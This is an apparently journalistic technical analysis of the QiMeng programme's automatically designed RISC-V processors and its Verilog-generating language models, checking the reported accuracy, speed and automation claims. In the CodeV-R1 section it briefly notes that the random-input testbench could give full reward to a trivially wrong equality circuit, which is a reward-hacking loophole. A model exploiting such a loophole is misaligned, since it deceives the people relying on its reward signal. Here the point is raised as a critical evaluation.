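The choice of instruction set helped keep the diagram small. QiMeng-CPU-v1 implements RISC-V 32IA, where I stands for the basic integer instructions and A for atomic ones, which let programs update shared memory safely. It lacks the M extension, which adds multiplication and division, so software must build these from simpler steps. A decision diagram for multiplication grows exponentially with the width of the numbers, whatever the bit order, and merging cannot prevent that.

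Other learning methods failed when Cheng and colleagues tried them on the same task. Ordinary decision trees, which do not merge nodes, grew too large. Neural networks could fit most of the examples, but their error rate stayed far above what a processor can tolerate. The language models could process only one example at a time, because each input-output pair took up about 2,000 tokens.

### Two theorems and their limits

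Cheng and colleagues support the method with two theorems, which appear in both papers. The first is that splitting a leaf never lowers the diagram's accuracy. After a split, either both halves keep the old guess and accuracy stays the same, or one half switches to a value that is right more often and accuracy rises. A diagram that has split on every bit is right for every input, so accuracy eventually reaches 100%.

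This holds only if each guess is the more common value. The method uses a sample of the outputs, and an unlucky sample can make it choose the less common value, so a split may occasionally reduce accuracy. The theorem also gives no rate of improvement, and it guarantees 100% accuracy only at full expansion, which could need 2^1798 leaves.

The second theorem concerns mistaken merges. Suppose that two functions differ on a share r of their inputs. A sample of K random inputs misses every difference with probability (1 − r)^K, and the merge then introduces an error of size r. The expected error is r(1 − r)^K, which is below 1/K for every r: sampling will probably expose a large difference, and a small one does little damage. From this, Cheng and colleagues derive a bound for a diagram built with T merging stages:

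P(error > δ) ≤ T / (Kδ)

As K grows, the bound shrinks to zero for any fixed δ. But the team capped sampling at a million examples per node, which makes the bound weak. For the team's claimed error rate of 10⁻¹³, the bound for a single merging stage is 1 / (10⁶ × 10⁻¹³), or 10 million, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. With 95% confidence, the bound guarantees only that one merging stage has introduced an error below 2 in 100,000. The actual error may be far smaller, since the proof assumes the worst case for r, but the evidence for the claimed accuracy has to come from tests of the finished circuit.

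### Where the correct answers came from

QiMeng-CPU-v1 is described as coming "only from input-output examples," and Cheng and colleagues name two sources for these examples. The first is random inputs, with outputs produced by an existing CPU with the same instruction set or by a functional simulator, a program that imitates the processor, such as the widely used emulator QEMU. The second is existing programs and test cases, which provide both inputs and outputs.

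Recorded tests alone could hardly be enough. For each leaf, the method needs new examples in which certain bits have particular values, up to a million per node, and a recording will rarely contain the right combinations. Both papers therefore include an "oracle" in their formal definition of the problem, which the method can query for the correct output for any input. In practice, this means a working model of the processor that the method is supposed to design.

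People wrote that model, QEMU, as a large body of C code. To write it, they had to read the RISC-V manual and turn each instruction into program logic. The method learns how this code behaves without reading it, so in effect it translates a simulator into a circuit. High-level synthesis, an older technique, also turns C programs into circuits, but it works from the program's text, which usually has to follow special rules.

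Conventional projects need such a model too. Engineers call it a golden model, and Design & Reuse's *Strategies for verifying microprocessors* explains that it may be an older version of the chip or a C program. They check the new design against it, but they still have to write and debug the hardware code themselves, which is the work BSD removes. The model is free to download for an established instruction set such as RISC-V, but for a new one, somebody would first have to decide what every instruction does and write a simulator.

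### The meaning of thirteen nines

Cheng and colleagues report an accuracy above 99.99999999999% on validation tests, or fewer than one error in 10¹³ cases. The team attributes the same standard to Intel's Pentium 4, inferring it from the number of tests Intel ran. According to a footnote in the 2023 paper, Intel ran a billion tests of 10,000 instructions each, "indicating that validation accuracy should be over" this level.

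The cited source, Bentley's *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor*, gives different numbers. Intel had simulated 2.384 × 10¹¹ clock cycles by tape-out, which a 1 GHz processor runs in about four minutes. Even though a Pentium 4 can complete a few instructions per cycle, the total is still well short of 10¹³. Intel also did far more than run tests and count failures. Its engineers found 7,855 logic bugs before tape-out, 1,554 of them by reading the code.

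Even 10¹³ tests without a failure would not quite prove the claim. A circuit that fails on a share p of inputs passes N random tests with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability is 5% when p ≈ 3/N, so N tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 3/N. For 10¹³ tests, the limit is 3 in 10¹³. Lowering it to 1 in 10¹³ would take 30 trillion tests without a failure. The team trained the design on fewer than 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest a billion as an example of a sufficient number of tests. If each were a single instruction, a billion tests would show only that the error rate is below 3 in a billion.

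In a 2026 abstract, Guan and colleagues report a higher accuracy for the same chip, 99.9999999999999%, or one error in 10¹⁵. This may be a mistake rather than a new measurement, because the conference paper already gives this figure in a passage that wrongly equates it with an error rate of 10⁻¹³.

A bigger problem is that any such percentage depends on how the testers choose the inputs. RISC-V has an instruction that jumps to another part of the program if two registers hold equal values. Two random 32-bit numbers have a one in 2^32 chance of being equal, or about one in 4.3 billion. If the method drew a million random examples for a leaf that covers this instruction and two particular registers, there would be a 99.98% chance that none contained an equal pair. The resulting circuit would then never take the jump. It would be right on almost every random input but unable to run any ordinary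 program, since programs compare values for equality all the time.

QiMeng-CPU-v1 runs ordinary programs, so its examples must have included rare cases. When the circuit fails a test, the method draws more examples from the test cases and refines the diagram. The tests therefore determine which rare cases the circuit handles correctly. The circuit will probably still get a rare case wrong if it appears in neither the random samples nor the tests, and the reported accuracy will not reveal the error.

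The Pentium 4 nearly shipped with an error of this kind. Bentley describes a bug in the multiplication of fractional numbers that random operands would trigger about once in 5 × 10²⁰ attempts. Ten trillion random multiplications would have had a 1 in 50 million chance of finding it. The faulty multiplier easily met the thirteen-nines standard, yet Bentley writes that the bug could have forced a recall like the one after the Pentium's division error in 1994. Intel caught it by formal verification, which covers all possible inputs.

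Formal verification needs an exact specification, and the BSD method works from examples to avoid needing one. But the finished diagram is ordinary logic, and Cheng and colleagues point out that a solver can check any part of it. A team with a formal description of the instruction set could use a solver to look for errors that sampling misses.

### The manufactured chip

The team converted the diagram into Verilog by turning each node into code, which commercial tools then translated into a netlist. After the design was checked on FPGAs, a factory manufactured it in a 65-nanometre process. The finished chip runs at 300 MHz. It boots version 5.15 of the Linux kernel and runs SPEC CINT 2000, a collection of realistic programs such as the file compressor gzip.

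Cheng and colleagues check that the processor works by running Linux and SPEC. An operating system is a demanding test because it uses much of the instruction set and an early mistake can stop it from starting. They measure speed with Dhrystone, on which the chip performs about as well as the Intel 80486SX, a cheaper 1991 version of the 486. *QiMeng-CPU-v2* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the chip's score as 16,200 repetitions of the benchmark's main loop per second.

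| | QiMeng-CPU-v1 | Intel 80486SX |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Sent to the factory in 2021 | On sale from 1991 |
| Clock rate | 300 MHz | 16 to 33 MHz |
| Dhrystone speed | About 16,200 loops per second | Similar |
| Logic gates | 4,272,680, probably before simplification | About 300,000, by the team's estimate for the 486 |

The chip needs a clock 9 to 19 times as fast to match the 486SX, so the automated design does roughly a tenth as much work per clock tick as the human one. The chip matches the 486SX in large part because its manufacturing process was far more advanced than any available in 1991.

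At 300 MHz, 16,200 loops per second means about 18,500 clock ticks per loop. A loop normally takes a few hundred instructions, so the processor takes dozens of ticks per instruction, even though its developers classify it as a single-cycle design. Most of that time is probably spent waiting for memory. The second processor has a circuit that predicts data from memory, and when the team left it out, the speed fell to 16,220 loops per second, almost the same as the first chip's. The 486SX had an 8-kilobyte cache, a small fast memory that avoids many such waits. The published layout of QiMeng-CPU-v1 has no label for a cache.

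The reported total of over 4 million gates probably describes the raw design, before synthesis software removed most of them as redundant. Cheng and colleagues compare this total with the 1.2 million transistors of a 486, which they convert to about 300,000 gates, making the automated design 14 times as large. But its core occupies only 0.276 square millimetres. In a 65-nanometre process, even a simple two-input gate takes up a little over one square micrometre, so the core has room for only about 200,000 of them. The raw design could account for the larger figure, since a multiplexer consists of about four simple gates and a million diagram nodes, each built as a multiplexer, would need about 4 million.

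If so, the manufactured core is smaller than a 486, although the 486's transistor count also includes its cache. The commercial tools would also account for more of the core's compactness than the headline figure suggests. The method still handled a far larger function than earlier automated work, where the largest circuit in the team's comparison has about 2,500 gates.

### Five hours of computing and the human share

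The method produced the core's logic in just under five hours. The team compares this with a processor that its engineers designed by hand, with the same registers and behaviour, in about 5,000 person-hours. The widely repeated claim that the design cycle became 1,000 times shorter comes from dividing the second figure by the first.

The 5,000 person-hours are an amount of labour, which a team of ten could complete in about three months of normal working time. The five hours are elapsed time on a cluster of 68 servers, each with two 20-core processors, or about 13,600 core-hours of computing. They exclude the years spent developing the method, though other designs can reuse that work. The method does save labour, but it would be 1,000 times faster in calendar time only if a single engineer did the manual version around the clock.

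Cheng and colleagues limit the comparison to the CPU core. They state that it excludes the physical design and the other parts of the chip, which include an Ethernet controller, an SD card controller and a phase-locked loop, which generates the clock signal. They report that the physical design ran from scripts, so much of it was also automatic, but engineers usually write such scripts.

People also defined the task. They chose the instruction set and listed the input and output bits, and so determined which storage cells the processor would have. They supplied the simulator and the test programs, and limited the search to at most 10 clusters per output bit, 10,000 nodes in any layer of the diagram and a million samples per node. The process seems to have run without them from the time it received the examples until the logic was finished. The Institute of Computing Technology's phrase "without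 human intervention" is accurate for that stage, which is ordinarily the most laborious part of front-end design, but not for the chip as a whole.

### The claim about the von Neumann architecture

Cheng and colleagues also write that their method "autonomously discovers" the von Neumann architecture. Von Neumann described this design in 1945, and most modern computers use it. A control unit interprets instructions, an arithmetic unit calculates, and a single memory holds both the program and its data.

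Their evidence is the structure of the finished diagram. Its upper layers work as a control unit and its lower layers as an arithmetic unit. They also identified smaller parts, such as an instruction decoder and a load-store unit.

However, the task already specified most of the architecture. The RISC-V instruction set requires a program counter that steps through instructions in memory, and the team gave the method this counter, the registers and the current instruction as input bits. The memory is outside the diagram. Any circuit that executes RISC-V instructions correctly must decode each instruction and perform the operation it specifies, so it will contain logic that a person could label as control and arithmetic.

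The layers also come in this order because the method splits first on the bits that improve accuracy most. The bits that identify the operation affect nearly every output, so they tend to come near the top, and each branch below them covers a narrower range of cases. Having parts that an engineer can recognise is still useful, because it makes a machine-made circuit easier to inspect and repair, though the method recovered this structure from the behaviour of a machine that already had it.

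An experiment with pipelining depended on human structure in the same way. A pipelined processor divides each instruction into stages and starts the next instruction before the previous one has finished, which allows a faster clock. The BSD method generated a two-stage version that runs at 600 MHz, twice the manufactured chip's clock speed. To do this, the team added input and output bits taken from the internal state of an existing pipelined design. The method filled in the logic between stages that people had already defined, and Cheng and colleagues say the next step is to do without this help.

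The group took that step in a paper for DAC 2024, a chip design conference. According to the Institute of Computing Technology, the new method traces how data flows between individual gates to decide where to divide the circuit. It improved performance by a factor of 1.57 on average and in some cases produced better pipelines than human designers had. The institute reports that throughput averaged 31% higher than in the human designs, while Zhang and colleagues give 37% for the same work.

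## The second processor, a faster design tested on programmable hardware

QiMeng-CPU-v2 keeps the first processor's instruction set but improves on its main weakness, speed. In a paper posted in May 2025, Cheng and colleagues report 6.29 million Dhrystone loops per second, about 380 times the first chip's score. They call this comparable to the Arm Cortex-A53, a small core announced in 2012 and later used in many cheap phones and the Raspberry Pi 3. The new logic again comes from a Binary Speculation Diagram (BSD), but now the diagram supplies a value that one instruction needs while another instruction is still computing it.

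### How one instruction holds up the next

A single-cycle processor starts an instruction only when the previous one has finished, which leaves much of the circuit idle at any moment. A superscalar processor has several execution units and can start several instructions on the same clock tick. QiMeng-CPU-v2 has four arithmetic units.

Extra units only help if the instructions are independent. Suppose a program contains these two:

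1. Read a number from memory and put it in register r1.
2. Add 5 to r1 and put the result in register r2.

The second instruction cannot start until r1 holds the number. Engineers call this a read-after-write dependency. If the memory takes 50 ticks to respond, the addition waits 50 ticks, no matter how many arithmetic units are free.

The processor can avoid the wait if it already has the number. For example, a small buffer may still hold a copy if the program recently read the same memory location. The processor can then pass the copy to the second instruction and run both at once. Computer architects have studied this idea, known as value prediction, since 1996. Their processors usually guess a value, check it later and undo the work if the guess was wrong. QiMeng-CPU-v2 has no mechanism for checking and undoing, so a wrong value would make the program go wrong.

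The original BSD method cannot build a predictor like this because it learns a function of the present inputs and keeps no record of earlier instructions. Cheng and colleagues add that record in an extension called the Stateful Binary Speculation Diagram, or State-BSD. Its state-selector chooses which internal values to keep in the buffer, and its state-speculator either uses them to supply a needed value or makes no prediction.

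The processor has three such predictors, one for data from memory, one for the registers and one for the program counter. The program counter predictor matters after a conditional jump, when the address of the next instruction depends on a comparison. On each tick, the predictors determine how many of the next few instructions can run together. An instruction can run with the others only if all three predictors can supply what it needs.

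### Choosing which values to keep

Each predictor has a buffer of only 2 kilobytes and must respond within one or two clock cycles, so the selector must choose values carefully. To measure how useful a set of values is, the team runs a sequence of instructions in a software simulator, records every value that a later instruction needed, and calculates the share that the set would have supplied.

The team searches for a good set by simulated annealing, a method that takes its name from the slow cooling of metal:

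1. Begin with a random set S and calculate its energy E(S), which is lower for a more useful set.
2. Make a small change to get a new set, S′.
3. If E(S′) is lower than E(S), adopt the new set.
4. If not, adopt it anyway with probability P = e^(−(E(S′) − E(S))/T).
5. Lower the temperature T and repeat, stopping when many attempts in a row have failed to produce a change.

For example, suppose the energy is the share of needed values that a set misses. The current set misses 40% and the changed one 42%, a difference of 0.02. At T = 0.05, the search accepts the worse set with probability e^(−0.4), or about 67%. At T = 0.005, the probability is e^(−4), or about 2%. Accepting bad changes early lets the search escape from a set that no single small change would improve.

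All of this happens before manufacture. Only the result is built into the hardware, as a switch that picks out the chosen values and a buffer that stores them. The choice therefore reflects the programs the team ran in the simulator, and Cheng and colleagues do not name these programs. If Dhrystone was one of them, the team tuned the selector to the same benchmark they later used to score it.

### Supplying a value or abstaining

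The speculator receives the current instruction and the contents of the buffer. It outputs a value, G_d, and a single bit, G_c, which is 1 when it abstains. If F is the correct value, the requirement for every possible input x is:

G_d(x) = F(x) or G_c(x) = 1

A circuit that always abstains meets this requirement but is useless. BSD expansion, which splits the function on one input bit at a time, improves on it by separating the cases where the buffer determines the answer from those where it doesn't. If an instruction reads memory location 1000 and the buffer holds a current copy of the value there, the speculator can supply that value. Otherwise it abstains and the instruction waits.

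Precision and coverage measure how well this works. Precision is the share of supplied values that are right, and coverage is the share of all dependent values that the predictor supplies. Low coverage only slows the processor, but low precision corrupts the program's results. If a processor handles a billion dependent values per second and the predictor supplies 70% of them, a precision of 99.9% would still feed 700,000 wrong values into the program every second. Cheng and colleagues therefore require 100% precision and accept that the predictor will sometimes supply no value when it could have supplied a right one.

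"Prediction" is a slightly misleading word here. If the speculator is right for every possible input, the instruction and the buffer must already determine the answer, and the circuit only finds it sooner. A cache does this for data from memory, but the first processor appears to lack one. In November 2026, Yunji Chen said that the second processor's design method could automatically add a cache and divide the circuit into pipeline stages, according to 张's Yicai report.

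The team can check the precision with an SMT solver, such as Z3, which looks for any input that breaks the rule. If it finds one, training continues with more examples until the speculator passes. This check is stronger evidence than the sampling used for the first processor because it covers all inputs. But it applies only to the predictors. The method starts from a complete single-cycle processor, and the predictors would not correct an error in it.

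Cheng and colleagues rely on tests to check the processor as a whole. The design correctly executed more than 10¹² instructions from Linux, the SPEC benchmark programs and other software. If those instructions were a random sample, the error rate would be below 3 in a trillion with 95% confidence. That bound is about 30 times weaker than the one claimed for the first processor, though real programs include more of the difficult cases.

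### What coverage is worth

Cheng and colleagues link coverage to speed through the average number of clock cycles per instruction, or CPI. A lower CPI means a faster processor. Their formula is:

CPI = L_p·C + CPI₀·(1 − C)

Here C is the coverage, L_p is the time an instruction takes when the predictor supplies its data, and CPI₀ is the average time per instruction without a predictor. Suppose CPI₀ is 4 ticks and L_p is 1.

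| Coverage | CPI | Speed relative to no predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.6 |
| 70.47% (State-BSD) | 1.89 | 2.1 |
| 74.9% (human-designed predictor) | 1.75 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 4.0 |

The two middle percentages are the team's own results. State-BSD reached 94% of the coverage of a human-designed predictor for the same architecture, and with these sample numbers the difference would make the processor about 8% slower. This comparison with human work is more informative than the one with the Cortex-A53, because only the predictor is supposed to differ, but Cheng and colleagues do not identify the human design or say how much effort went into it.

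### Where the 380-fold gain comes from

A 380-fold gain is too large to fit the formula. Even if L_p were zero, the speed could rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − C), which is 3.4 at a coverage of 70.47%. When the team varied the buffer size, it measured gains far above that limit.

| Buffer size | Coverage | Measured gain | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 128 bytes | 12.8% | 2.17 | 1.15 |
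| 256 bytes | 16.5% | 2.55 | 1.20 |
| 512 bytes | 29.7% | 5.51 | 1.42 |
| 1 kilobyte | 35.7% | 7.66 | 1.56 |
| 2 kilobytes | 86.7% | 142 | 7.5 |
| 4 kilobytes | 86.8% | 143 | 7.6 |

(Cheng and colleagues print the speeds for the two largest buffers ten times too low, but the gains beside them agree with the headline score. They also leave unexplained why coverage here is 86.7% when the overall figure is 70.47%. One possibility is that the higher figure counts single values and the lower one whole instructions, which need all three predictors.)

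The mismatch most likely arises because the formula treats every dependency as equally slow. A wait for a register may last one clock cycle and a wait for memory a hundred, so a buffer that removes the memory waits speeds up the processor far more than its coverage suggests. The effect of buffer size also suggests this explanation. Doubling the buffer from 1 to 2 kilobytes makes the processor almost 19 times faster, but doubling it again changes almost nothing. Caches behave this way when they become just large enough to hold all the data a program keeps using.

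The team also tested each predictor separately. The memory predictor raised the score 246-fold, from 16,220 loops per second to 3.99 million. The register predictor added 5% and the program-counter predictor 3%. These tests cannot all have used the finished design, because the score in the program-counter test was 9.96 million, compared with 6.29 million for the complete processor. The exact contribution of each change is therefore uncertain. Judging by either the buffer test or the memory test, though, all the other changes, including a faster clock and parallel execution, account for a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.7. Most of the 380-fold gain seems to come from fixing the first processor's slow access to memory.

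It is hard to tell how much parallel execution contributed. In May 2025 Cheng and colleagues reported that the processor averaged about 2.3 clock cycles per instruction (CPI) on the FPGA. A processor that finished one instruction per cycle would have a CPI of 1, and four arithmetic units could in theory bring that down to 0.25. The version published at the IJCAI conference in August, *Automated Superscalar Processor Design by Learning Data Dependencies* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does not give the CPI.

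Neither version gives a clock rate, and the published numbers are hard to reconcile with any plausible one. If a Dhrystone loop takes about 300 instructions, 6.29 million loops per second means 1.9 billion instructions per second. At 2.3 clock cycles per instruction, that would require a 4.3 GHz clock, far too fast for a small core in a 28-nanometre process. Perhaps the team inverted the ratio and meant 2.3 instructions per cycle. The clock would then run at about 820 MHz, which is realistic and 2.7 times the first chip's 300 MHz. This is a guess, because the instruction count is approximate.

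The FPGA itself could not have run at this speed. Even with all four units busy on every tick, reaching the score would require a clock of about 470 MHz, and large processors on FPGAs usually run at around 100 MHz. The May version describes 6.2 million loops per second as "simulated performance", and the August version calls it simulated performance on the FPGA. The figure is probably a projection for the planned chip. If so, the factor of 380 compares a forecast for one processor with the score of another that had already been manufactured.

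### Dhrystone and the Cortex-A53

Reinhold Weicker wrote Dhrystone in 1984 to imitate the systems programs of the time. It repeats a short sequence of integer arithmetic, comparisons and string copying on the same few pieces of data. Even a very small cache can hold that data, and the jumps follow the same pattern on each pass. The score also depends heavily on the compiler and on the library routines that copy and compare strings. A processor may therefore score well on Dhrystone but run a large program slowly.

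QiMeng-CPU-v2 achieved its best result as soon as its buffer reached 2 kilobytes, but a web browser or a compiler works on many megabytes. A Cortex-A53 has 8 to 64 kilobytes of first-level data cache and can have up to 2 megabytes of second-level cache, so QiMeng-CPU-v2 would probably fall well behind it on larger programs.

On Dhrystone itself, the match with the A53 is fair. Manufacturers usually report Dhrystone results in DMIPS, which is the number of loops per second divided by 1,757, the score of a 1970s minicomputer. QiMeng-CPU-v2 gets about 3,580 DMIPS. The usual figure for the A53 is 2.3 DMIPS per megahertz, so a single core would reach the same score at about 1.56 GHz, an ordinary speed for an A53 in a phone. Without a clock rate for QiMeng-CPU-v2, it is impossible to tell which processor does more work per clock cycle.

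The team could have made a better comparison. Its FPGA board, a Xilinx ZCU104, carries a chip with four real Cortex-A53 cores next to the programmable logic, but Cheng and colleagues report no side-by-side test. They say they also used CoreMark, a benchmark introduced in 2009 to replace Dhrystone, but give no score. They used SPEC only to check that the processor works. A SPEC score would have allowed a comparison with current designs, such as the academy's own Xiangshan, a high-performance RISC-V core that scores 16.5 points per gigahertz on SPEC CPU2006, according to Design & Reuse's *China’s tech self-sufficiency drive reaches new milestone with powerful RISC-V chips* (2026).

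The A53 is also a 64-bit core with circuits for multiplication, division and fractional numbers. QiMeng-CPU-v2 is a 32-bit core and, like its predecessor, has none of these circuits.

Cheng and colleagues put the core's area at 0.80 square millimetres and its power consumption at 272 milliwatts. Since no chip existed, these must be estimates from design software. Registers take up 10% of the area but use 80% of the power. The team gives no such figures for the A53, and the power figure is hard to interpret without a clock rate, because a circuit uses more power when it runs faster.

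The reported total of about 17 million gates would not fit in this area. The simplest gate in a 28-nanometre process covers roughly half a square micrometre, so the area has room for about 1.6 million. As with the first processor, the larger number is probably the count before synthesis.

### Pipelines that the method divides by itself

The group's other method for increasing speed is automatic pipelining. A pipelined processor overlaps its instructions, so it has the same dependencies. In the earlier example, the addition may reach the stage where it needs r1 before the number has arrived. Engineers handle this with speculation and with forwarding, a direct connection that carries a result back to an earlier stage as soon as it is available.

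Tools could do part of this work long before QiMeng. *Automated pipeline design* describes a tool that adds forwarding paths, and interlocks that make an instruction wait when necessary, to a processor that has neither. Its developers formally verified the algorithm.

The method in *Revisiting Automatic Pipelining* (2024), the group's DAC paper, works on single gates, whereas earlier tools mostly traced whole values. In an adder, for example, the lowest bit of the sum is ready almost at once, but the highest has to wait until the carry has passed through all the lower positions. A tool that works on gates can send the early bits ahead instead of holding the whole sum until the slowest bit is ready.

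A greedy search, which always takes the best next step, finds these short signal paths and packs their gates into fewer neighbouring stages. For speculation, the method builds a simpler circuit that approximates the original and checks it with formal verification. The team tested the method on two standard collections of test circuits and on a large RISC-V processor.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method's pipelines achieve 37% higher throughput than manually designed ones. If both pipelines divide the same circuit, this is the programme's best evidence of beating human designers at a hardware task. The strength of this evidence depends largely on how good the manual pipelines were, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe them.

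It is unclear whether QiMeng-CPU-v2 uses this method. Chen credited the processor with automatic pipelining, but Cheng and colleagues do not mention it in describing the design, and Zhang and colleagues present the processor and the method as separate projects.

### What people contributed to the design

Cheng and colleagues write that they identified the three types of dependency by "following the paradigm of human-designed processors". Human designers had applied value prediction to memory and to registers by the late 1990s. The team also took the selector's principle from existing practice, in which a buffer keeps the data a program has used most recently. Someone also had to choose four arithmetic units, three predictors and a 2-kilobyte buffer in each.

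Within that plan, the method worked out which values to store and generated the logic that uses them. This work is laborious for people, and automating it with a precision of 100% is a real advance on the first processor. But the team supplied the idea that made the design fast, which was to keep recently used data close at hand. The World Internet Conference's phrase "fully automated designed superscalar processor core" is too broad, because people settled the overall structure in advance.

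The A53 was a modest target even when it was new. Arm designed it as its small, efficient core and announced the faster Cortex-A57 on the same day.

### From the FPGA to silicon

Cheng and colleagues wrote in both May and August 2025 that they were taping out the processor in a 28-nanometre process. Nobody seems to have reported a finished chip by early December 2026. The World Internet Conference (2025) described the processor in November 2025 without mentioning one. Guan and colleagues repeat the comparison with the A53 in the abstract of their 2026 review article but give no new measurements there. Chen repeated the comparison in November 2026, and 张 quotes nothing from him about a manufactured chip.

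The silence does not mean the tape-out failed. The team published the first processor's results 18 months after its tape-out, and by November 2026 about the same time had passed since the second tape-out was first mentioned. Tests on the FPGA have shown that the logic can run Linux and SPEC, but the speed is still a simulated figure. With a working chip, the team could measure the clock rate and power consumption, and others could run larger programs.

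## Benchmark tests of the models that write hardware code

QiMeng's language models turn English descriptions of circuits into Verilog, a task that neither of its processors required. The team has published several of these models since 2024, intending them as steps toward the planned LPCM. In 2025 the best known, CodeV-R1, scored close to DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model almost a hundred times its size. Other general-purpose models have since scored much higher than both.

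### From a description to Verilog

A typical request might be: "Build a 4-bit counter that counts from 0 to 9 and then returns to 0. An active-high synchronous reset sets it to 0." This is a correct answer:

```verilog
module counter(input clk, input reset, output reg [3:0] q);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset || q == 9) q <= 0;
    else q <= q + 1;
endmodule
```

On each clock tick, the circuit returns to 0 if the reset signal is on or the count has reached 9. Otherwise it adds 1. Small mistakes can change the hardware but leave the code valid. Replacing 9 with 10 gives the counter eleven steps. Omitting `[3:0]`, which makes q four bits wide, leaves q as a single bit that alternates between 0 and 1. Adding `or posedge reset` to the second line makes the reset act immediately, although a "synchronous" reset should wait for the next tick.

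Real hardware descriptions often leave out details that a model then has to infer. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists bit widths, reset conventions and unusual cases among these. Models also have far less public Verilog than Python to learn from, partly because companies keep their hardware designs secret.

### How the tests work

The team reports most of its results on two benchmarks. VerilogEval v2 has 156 small problems, each available as either a partly written module to complete or a full written specification. Where the source reports the two forms separately, the VerilogEval v2 scores below are for the specification form. RTLLM v2 is generally harder and has 50 designs, including the 29 from version 1.1.

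For each problem, a testbench feeds inputs to the model's circuit in simulation and checks the outputs. Researchers usually collect several answers per problem and calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n answers pass, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 5 of 20 answers pass, pass@1 is 25% and pass@5 is about 81%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. A high pass@5 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five answers is right, so pass@1 is the more practical measure.

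### CodeV and the shortage of descriptions

Plenty of Verilog on GitHub lacks a usable description, so a model cannot learn to follow requests from it directly. *CodeV* (2024) used ChatGPT to summarise existing code, first in detail and then as a short request, producing about 165,000 pairs of descriptions and code. The team fine-tuned open models on these pairs, and also trained them to fill gaps in unfinished code and to write Chisel, another hardware language.

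The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solves 23.0% of the problems in VerilogEval v2, and the version trained on CodeV's pairs of descriptions and code solves 44.8%. But nobody had checked that each description matched its code, and when the team reused the collection a year later, it had to discard about 30,000 samples with invalid syntax.

### CodeV-R1 and automatic checking

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, added a way to check the pairs and trained the model to reason before it answers. Their procedure has five steps:

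1. DeepSeek-V3 writes descriptions of about 150,000 pieces of code from GitHub.
2. DeepSeek-R1 reads only the descriptions and writes new code, along with its reasoning.
3. The team removes problems that smaller models can already solve, leaving 87,000. A 7-billion-parameter model learns to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and code on these, a method called distillation.
4. An automatic testbench compares DeepSeek-R1's code with the original. If the two behave alike, the description probably contained everything that mattered. The team keeps about 3,100 of these problems, leaving out those the distilled model always solves.
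5. The model practises on the 3,100 problems by reinforcement learning, earning 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0 for anything else.

In step 5, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the training rewards those that beat the group's average. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and a wrong one gets about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, they score the same, so the training skips the problem. The whole process took 2,656 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, which is a small amount for a language model.

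The testbench identifies the clock and reset signals in the original code, then runs both circuits on the same random inputs and compares their outputs. For a circuit without memory, it tries 100,000 inputs. For one with memory, it runs 100 sequences of 500 clock cycles with an orderly reset at the start, and another 100 with resets at random moments. Zhu and colleagues found that it wrongly rejects only 0.3% of correct code, compared with 7.6% for testbenches written by DeepSeek-V3. But when they had DeepSeek-V3 plant subtle errors in circuits with memory, their testbench caught only 65% of them, compared with 40% for the DeepSeek-V3 testbenches.

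As with QiMeng-CPU-v1, random inputs almost never include rare cases such as two equal 32-bit numbers. A circuit that is meant to detect equality but always outputs 0 would therefore almost certainly receive the full reward.

Even so, the practice improved the model, especially on RTLLM:

| Model | Parameters | VerilogEval v2 | RTLLM v1.1 | RTLLM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV-R1 after distillation | 7 billion | 65.2% | 57.4% | 57.2% |
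| CodeV-R1 after reinforcement learning | 7 billion | 68.8% | 72.9% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 77.5% | 64.8% | 64.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68.6% for VerilogEval v2.) CodeV-R1 beat its teacher on RTLLM but scored almost 9 points lower on VerilogEval. Its lead equals less than two of the 50 designs on RTLLM v2 and a little over two of the 29 on version 1.1. This was still a strong result for such a small model in 2025.

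A later test by the same institute makes the original result less certain. *RTL-Interact* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports new CodeV-R1 scores of 53.3% on VerilogEval v2 and 64.4% on RTLLM v2. The new test took 5 answers per problem instead of the original 20 and used a lower temperature setting, which makes a model's answers less varied. These differences probably don't account for a drop of 15 points.

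### Credit for single signals and clearer descriptions

CodeV-R1 learns nothing from an answer that is almost right. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) uses such answers by checking each output signal separately. If a module has two outputs, a and d, and the model gets only d right, the code for d may still be correct. This is because Verilog describes wires and gates that work in parallel, whereas in software one faulty line can spoil everything that runs after it. The method traces back from d through the signals it depends on and extracts only the code for d and those signals.

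Training then uses pairs of answers in which one gets a signal right and the other gets it wrong. It minimises this loss:

L = −log σ(β[Σ_right log(π/π₀) − Σ_wrong log(π/π₀)])

π is the probability that the model now gives to a token of code, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The formula is the same as in direct preference optimisation, a common training method, except that SALV sums only over the lines for the signal in question, so the model is not encouraged to repeat the mistakes in the rest of the module.

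In the team's tests, ordinary preference training on fully correct modules scored 57.1% on RTLLM v2. Adding partly correct modules lowered the score to 55.9%, but ignoring their faulty lines during training raised it to 62.0%. With partly correct modules alone, ignoring the faulty lines made almost no difference (54.1%, compared with 54.7% when they were included), so the benefit seems to come from combining the two kinds of module.

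Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CRUX*, worked on the description instead. They noticed that the CodeV model solved 58.3% of VerilogEval v2 in its completion form and only 44.8% from specifications, although the circuits are the same. Their model therefore writes a structured summary before any code. It has three parts, which for the counter might be:

- **Module interface:** inputs clk and reset, and a 4-bit output q.
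- **Core functions:** count upwards by one on each clock tick.
- **Key considerations:** 0 follows 9, and the reset waits for the next tick.

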